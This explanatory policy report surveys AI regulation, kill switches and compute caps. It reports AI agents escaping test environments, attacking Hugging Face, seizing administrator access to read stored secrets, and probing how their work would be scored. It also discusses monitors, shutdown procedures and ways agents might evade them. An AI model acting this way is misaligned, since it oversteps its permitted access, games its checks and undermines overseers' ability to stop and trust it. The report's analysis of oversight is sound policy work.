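Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

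The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. Without this power, a developer with something to hide might do best to refuse every inspection.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict a model and that fines are its strongest power. The European Commission's *Article 93* partly supports him, because it only lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request, which can make a dangerous model very expensive to keep selling, but it can't switch the model off. Scannell also pointed out that a restricted model might remain available on the internet, which is a particular problem with open-weight models.

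### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The 2026 breaches happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and attacks a real company.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the journalist Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". This supports the case for a broad exemption, because a model that its developer never intends to sell, like the research model that helped attack Hugging Face, might then fall outside the Act.

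The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It told MLex that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

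The Act's wording partly supports the Commission, because developers must reduce risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That duty would achieve little if it began only at release. However, the duty falls on "providers", and the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market. A court could reasonably accept either reading. Developers would find it much harder to claim the exemption for tests of a model already on sale in Europe.

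If the broad reading prevails, the Act will not cover many of the most capable models, and developers will have a reason to describe more of their internal work as testing. Victims could still turn to other laws. Gori mentions the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product involuntarily. He asks whether that defence should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

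### European enforcement so far

The AI Office began by sending more than 30 companies requests for information about security, access for outside testers and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Citing Euronews, Constantin adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the breaches, but that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

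On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, so the investigations could test how far the exemption reaches. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

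The clearest finding on compliance so far is that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems incident in September and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. According to Euractiv, OpenAI also didn't report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

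OpenAI therefore reported only the most serious of these three incidents. It is less clear whether the company broke the law, because the Act is open to interpretation on how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

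A regulator that relies on these reports hears only about incidents that the developer notices and considers serious. If a developer notices 60% of its incidents and considers half of those serious, the regulator will learn of 30%. Clearer definitions could lead the developer to report more of the incidents it notices, but finding the ones it misses requires better internal monitoring or inspectors who look for themselves.

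### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

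The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, so the law relies more on publicity than on punishment.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

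Both laws and SB 315 in Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The government would almost certainly learn of the worst of these without a report. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

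Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. One was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Deception was harder to establish, because the agents might just have used every available means to do their task. The later finding that many agents aimed to learn how the scoring program would check their work makes deception more plausible. It is weaker evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe, the condition Arnold and Llerena considered hardest to satisfy.

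Such a definition requires a company to interpret an incident before it has to report it, though the main purpose of a report is to give officials the facts to do that themselves. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose security failures. A company could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem and a full account afterwards. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason to assess less.

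The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would adopt some of these ideas. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require incident reports within 72 hours and create a public federal register of large frontier developers. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical incident do not require harm, whereas most of those in the state laws do.

An early dispute in California shows how hard it is to hold companies to plans they write themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous. If a law only enforces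 a company's own plan, the company has a reason to make few commitments or to word them vaguely.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives regulators a source of information that managers don't control. This could matter a great deal when executives ignore internal warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

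### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied mainly on promises. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), from eight more in September. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

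*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four parts. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, as should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

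The original text gave no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

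The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord asks for an outside audit, which SB 53 doesn't require. A company that falsely and publicly claimed to have an auditor might also face a lawsuit for misleading its customers or investors. But each company hires its own auditor, and there is good evidence from another industry that this arrangement weakens audits.

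In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

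An AI company's safeguards are harder to measure than factory smoke, so auditors would have even more room to favor the company. Governments could still copy the Gujarat design by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act's protection is weaker. It has Congress's audit agency review each year whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they examine.

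### The case for licensing

None of these regimes requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. Licensing would add that requirement. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate committee that an agency license the most capable AI systems and have the power to take licences away. The same year, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues discussed a licence to deploy frontier models, and possibly one to develop them, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Aguirre goes further and demands guarantees of safety before anyone develops the most dangerous systems.

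The main advantage of licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company has to show that it is ready before it can proceed, whereas a reporting law lets it proceed until somebody shows that it has done something wrong. This matters most when a mistake can't be reversed, as with the release of an open-weight model.

A licence required only for release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. A licence to train, with conditions on how the company tests the model, could have covered those tests. But it would also cover more research, and officials would have to judge a model before anyone knew exactly what it could do.

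Critics can fairly object that, as long as nobody can verify alignment, a licence might do little more than endorse an untested claim, and might even give the public false confidence. But a licence could depend on things inspectors can check, such as whether a test machine has an internet connection, whether anyone watches the agents, and who can stop a run. Inspectors checking these things might have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests and the lack of monitoring in OpenAI's. They probably wouldn't have found the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

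### Capture, capacity and speed

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it to suit themselves, a problem now called regulatory capture. Large AI companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can, so strict rules may protect them from competition. Some people will therefore be suspicious of OpenAI's new support for binding national rules, a reversal reported in Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). National rules could also replace stricter state ones.

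Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. The objection applies at least as strongly to self-regulation such as the White House Accord, under which the signatories meet to set their own safety standards. The risk of capture justifies controls on how officials and auditors are paid and what jobs they take next, but it does little to justify leaving the companies in charge.

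The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about both regulatory capture and a shortage of expertise among officials. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's certification, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI regulators face a similar temptation to rely on the companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, roughly one for each company that received the first requests for information.

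Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks enough political backing, money and technical expertise. Providing these is easier than passing a new law. Regulators could also share their work. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU, including the United States, if both sides agree on how to protect it.

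Speed is a harder problem. If the Commission opens its investigations in December, about five months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and any fine would come later. By then the developers will have moved on to newer models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model at fault and now uses a different one. He suggests that regulators decide in advance what they could require after an incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

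Governments can act much faster. The US issued its June export order within three days of Fable 5's release, but didn't give detailed reasons. A law could let a regulator impose a short emergency restriction if it publishes its reasons, then require it to justify any extension in court. Regular inspections would also help, because they examine how a company tests all its models and don't become obsolete when it replaces one.

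### Public support

Americans favoured stronger regulation even before the breaches of 2026. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent chose "not far enough" and 21% "too far".

In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,000 US adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed.

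These are large margins, and the Gallup result is more useful because the question included a drawback. But neither question was about licences, inspections or any particular law. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking mainly of their privacy. Support might fall if the drawback were more concrete, such as losing a familiar chatbot for 19 days.

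## Emergency shutdown by companies and governments

Audits and fines take months, but an AI agent that is attacking other computers can do serious harm within hours. Somebody has to be able to stop it first and investigate afterwards. Developers can already stop models running on their own machines, though OpenAI's agents carried on for weeks after the first warning signs. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest developers to have this ability and let the government order them to use it.

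### Why there is no single plug

Powerful models run on many computers at once, so switching off one server doesn't stop them, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out. Developers have several ways to intervene, but each can leave something running.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model's computation | New decisions by every copy on those servers | Programs that agents have already started |
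| Cut off a user | Requests from that account | The same person's other accounts, and the developer's own agents |
| Revoke credentials | Access to the systems that those passwords or keys open | Access through credentials that nobody knows the agent has |
| Slow the service | Part of the activity, harmful or not | The rest of it |
| Find and delete copies | Copies on machines the developer can reach | Copies that other people hold |

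The closest equivalent to unplugging an AI system is halting inference, the computation a trained model uses to produce its answers. An agent can't choose its next step without inference, but halting it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. For example, stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed the harmful software it put online during Anthropic's tests.

Partial shutdowns are useful because most emergencies involve only some of a model's users or agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it, as an AI with a reason to keep running might do.

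Copies on machines the developer doesn't control are the hardest to stop. NEPIC, a British industry group, notes that a local device can be shut down remotely only if there is a way to reach it and the user hasn't disabled the command. Someone who had stolen the weights would meet neither condition. Unless AI chips needed authorisation to run, the developer would have to find the machines and ask their owners, cloud companies or the police to turn them off.

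A switch can also fail because the AI has taken over the computer the switch runs on. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, though staff could still stop the runs. A developer would be safer if it kept its stop controls on separate machines with separate passwords and had staff practise using them.

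### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stop procedure that the company rewrote after the Hugging Face breach. Automated detectors monitor the model continuously and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims for the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are on call day and night. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity.

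The rule covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs.

The most valuable change is that staff who are unsure about an alert must now show that it is false before they let a run continue. The team that let a run continue after the alert of 27 June would have had to do this first. OpenAI's staff had repeatedly failed to recognise new kinds of danger, and they no longer have to recognise one before they can act on it.

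An agent can still do a lot in 30 minutes. If it takes one action every five seconds, it takes 360 in that time, or 720 if the alert also takes its full 30 minutes to arrive. At that pace, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would take about 500,000 actions in the hour. Most might be harmless, but the agents would have plenty of time to copy data or obtain new passwords.

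The response on 19 July was much slower. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At one action every five seconds, an agent could take about 4,000 actions in that time. The agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, so a pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have prevented that theft.

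But staff connected the alert to the ExploitGym tests only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is therefore building tools to find and halt tests across the company by agent, task or type of work. Without such tools, staff might have to stop everything to meet the deadline.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it paged didn't respond quickly. The company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic stop after ten seconds would allow an agent two actions instead of 360. However, monitoring still misses some misconduct, which wouldn't trigger a stop.

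Restarting needs rules too. After its hasty restart in early July, OpenAI now plans to define who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay was expensive, and OpenAI imposed it only after a public breach.

### When a false alarm costs more than a late stop

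Stopping an AI is worthwhile on average if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping. For example, if stopping would prevent a breach that does $100 million of damage, and pausing a test costs $100,000, a pause is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. If the same model supports banks and hospitals, and switching it off would cost $50 million, the threshold is 50%.

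OpenAI's rule therefore suits tests, which staff can usually run again the next day. For a service that many people depend on, making stopping cheaper is better than waiting until the danger is nearly certain. If slowing the service or suspending only some accounts would prevent the same damage for $1 million, the threshold for acting falls to a 1% chance of that damage.

When a model is widely used, false alarms are a problem even for an accurate monitor. Suppose customers give a model a million tasks a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Spending 30 minutes on each alarm would take about 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

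OpenAI automatically stops suspicious tasks in its released Astra models. It warns customers that this can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. People using ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but a task that reaches the model through another company's software stops without that option. Asking the customer is a reasonable check on an agent that has strayed from its instructions, but it doesn't help if the customer is the attacker.

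### The AI Kill Switch Act

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training the most expensive AI models, to have a way to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Neither of the two AI safety bills he signed in 2026 contains a kill-switch requirement, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers a company only if it meets both of two financial thresholds, although press accounts differ on whether both are required. The company must operate a covered AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at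 least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A covered system is one whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

A company with a billion-dollar model and no sales would therefore be exempt, and so would one that earned $600 million from a model developed with $50 million of computing power. Revenue from other products wouldn't count. A start-up could release a very dangerous model, and the law wouldn't cover it until the following year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so it could probably close some of these gaps.

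Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, but the bill's text applies that condition to the company, not to each system. A developer covered because of a commercial model might therefore also need to be able to stop an expensive model it used only internally.

The bill requires a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent operations to a backup. It must take into account the risk to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't have to require backups.

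The government could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
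- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The last of these is so broad that it might cover a sales agent that offered unauthorised discounts to win good reviews. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for an emergency, so the department would often need to learn of the danger some other way.

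Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that an incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as is practical, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

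A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. Asking the secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

Fines are limited to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include the duties to obey the order, preserve weights and notify users. A company that defied an order for 30 days could owe up to $600 million. The lower limit applies to a company without the required shutdown abilities, which could owe up to $60 million for 30 days. The department must offer a hearing before it imposes a fine, and a minor violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering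 it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control and in which Lieu will chair the House Democratic Caucus. On 1 December he said Congress should set broad standards and let agencies fill in the details (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He also plans a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year.

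The proposal has support in both parties, but that may not be enough to pass it. In September the Senate blocked a different kill-switch bill by the Republican John Kennedy (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who can activate them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. Lieu and Moran's bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after a covered incident. It allows anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown, depending on the severity of the incident.

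The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. The bill's emergency power might not have applied to either event. Tom's Hardware points out that the breach happened during a test, and the bill excludes structured testing. One could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the breach, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured test, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

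The June order concerned a user's ability to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody reported that the model had resisted shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors, pursued its own goals or caused deaths or large losses. This bill gives the government little help in acting on a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature, because AIs can't yet seize computers and prevent people from shutting them down. Giella reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. Monitoring has to come first, since nobody will use a shutdown switch if they don't know there is a problem. But OpenAI's alert in June achieved nothing, so there also needs to be a duty to act on what monitoring reveals.

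The June order also shows how a government might misuse a shutdown power. Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had acted as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix a serious flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court.

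None of this proves that the order was political. Rozenshtein considers its legal basis plausible, although he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was political, because the government published neither its legal basis nor a standard for issuing such orders. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a process. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had called for much the same, including protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

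The AI Kill Switch Act would be an improvement because it names the triggers and requires a report to Congress. But the official who issues an order also decides whether to reconsider it, and the vague fourth trigger leaves that official a lot of discretion. A company could be offline for weeks before a court ruled.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would itself be dangerous, partly because a hacker who gained control of it could turn off every service that relies on the model. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, but that would also slow a shutdown in a real emergency. Smaller stops could still require only one person's approval.

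A legitimate shutdown can do similar damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on a model the government orders offline. If a hospital used such a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, a sudden shutdown could harm patients unless pharmacists were ready to take over. An older version of the model could replace it quickly but might share the fault that caused the shutdown. A model from another company is less likely to share that fault, though the hospital would have to pay for it and test it in advance.

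TechTarget reports that some businesses are already adding terms such as kill-switch clauses to their contracts with AI suppliers. A contract can let a customer stop an AI agent in its own systems without waiting for the developer or the government. It could also require the supplier to keep a backup available, but it can't keep a model running against a government order.

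## Limits on computing power and bans on superintelligence

Kill switches shut down AI systems that already exist. Some advocates of control would rather stop developers from building the most dangerous systems, and most of these advocates would do it by controlling chips.

Software is easy to copy and send across borders, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level above which California's SB 53 applies, in 90 days. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, roughly half the maximum for Nvidia's widely used H100, the developer needs nearly 26,000 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the whole order would cost about $800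 million. A purchase of that size is hard to hide, and so is the electricity the chips use.

Few companies can supply AI chips. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre points out that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a handful of companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. With these firms' cooperation, governments could track nearly every new AI chip. Aguirre admits that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to its danger. But nobody can yet measure danger directly, so limits on compute have the advantage that inspectors can count operations.

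### Aguirre's caps and licences

Aguirre proposes two caps. One limits the total computation that goes into any AI output, including the model's training, to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote in 2025. The other limits the speed at which a system runs to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, so that it can't act too quickly for people to control. A cluster of chips running at that speed would reach the first cap in about four months. Developers would have to report their computation once it reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total or 10<sup>18</sup> a second, which is roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s running a model.

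The chips would help enforce the caps. Each would contain a secret cryptographic key, as many phones do, which lets it sign messages that nobody else can forge. The chip's seller or a regulator could then remotely license it to do a fixed amount of computation for training or running AI models. When the chip had used up its allowance, it would stop until it received a new licence.

A chip with a metered licence stops working when it receives no new licence, whereas some kill switches work only if a stop command reaches the chip. A thief who cut the connection to a metered chip would therefore soon have a useless chip. The need for new licences also makes the licensing authority very powerful, but Aguirre suggests that several authorities could share control. For example, if each licence needed signatures from any three of five authorities, no single government could grant or block one alone.

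Signed messages would also help to locate a chip. If the chip answers a signal within two milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back at the speed of light, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the station that sent it. Chips could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. With "attested training", a developer could produce a cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model, which an inspector could check without trusting the developer's records.

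Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed renewable chip licences in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They were mainly concerned with export controls. A regulator could decline to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, which would then stop working properly. They found that many AI chips already had some of the necessary security features, but manufacturers would need to strengthen these features against skilled attackers with physical access to the chip.

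Some parts of these schemes are much closer to working than others. Remote locking is routine. Apple can disable a stolen phone, and Intel and IBM sell processors with extra capacity that they unlock after the customer pays. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, though customers could choose whether to install it. Attestation is less reliable. Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* (2025) that they had forged attestations from current Intel and AMD server processors that they physically possessed. The forgeries also undermined the protections on Nvidia's AI chips.

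This is a serious weakness because a government that wanted to cheat would also have the chips. Scher and colleagues therefore don't rely on remote checks. They consider the technology immature and note that an owner of hidden chips could decline to install the controlling software. They would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access, then gradually replace some inspections with better chip security.

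### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Suppose that every year they need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability. After four years, a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve what originally took 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as much compute.

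The true rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that between 2012 and 2023 developers took about 8.4 months to halve the compute they needed for the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. *The Closing Window* lists estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over four years, small differences in the yearly rate compound into a very large difference in the total.

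| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective training under a fixed cap after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the 2024 estimate | 1.8-fold | 10 times as much |
| Middle of the 2024 estimate | 2.7-fold | 52 times |
| Rate used by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 81 times |
| Fast end of the 2024 estimate | 6.3-fold | 1,600 times |
| Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 60-fold | 13 million times |

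A steady yearly rate is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from an older language model design to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A cap might therefore work well for several years and then fail with little warning.

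The same research is somewhat reassuring about small computers, because methods that help a giant data centre may do little for a hobbyist. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for training runs of about 10<sup>16</sup> operations the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over the same period. However, 10<sup>16</sup> operations is a millionth of the lowest threshold in the proposals discussed here, so this evidence doesn't show that a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips would be harmless.

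Governments can respond by lowering the caps, and Aguirre expects they may have to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to measure how far. Researchers rate models on a common scale of ability, then track the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to reach a given rating. A regulator could lower its cap as that amount falls.

Regulators can't keep lowering limits on computing power for long to offset better algorithms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and allows clusters of more than 16 H100s only at monitored sites. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the training limit would have to fall to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations after four years, and the cluster limit to less than one chip after three. Inspections would then have to extend to universities and small businesses, and eventually to people's homes.

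Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more efficient algorithms. They say this would normally be a bad idea but see no alternative, because a cap on chips alone would not stop algorithms from improving. Their case is stronger if AI systems do much of the research, since that could erode the cap faster. However, the restriction would be much harder to enforce than a cap on chips, because researchers can have ideas without buying anything.

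### Three ways to enforce a limit

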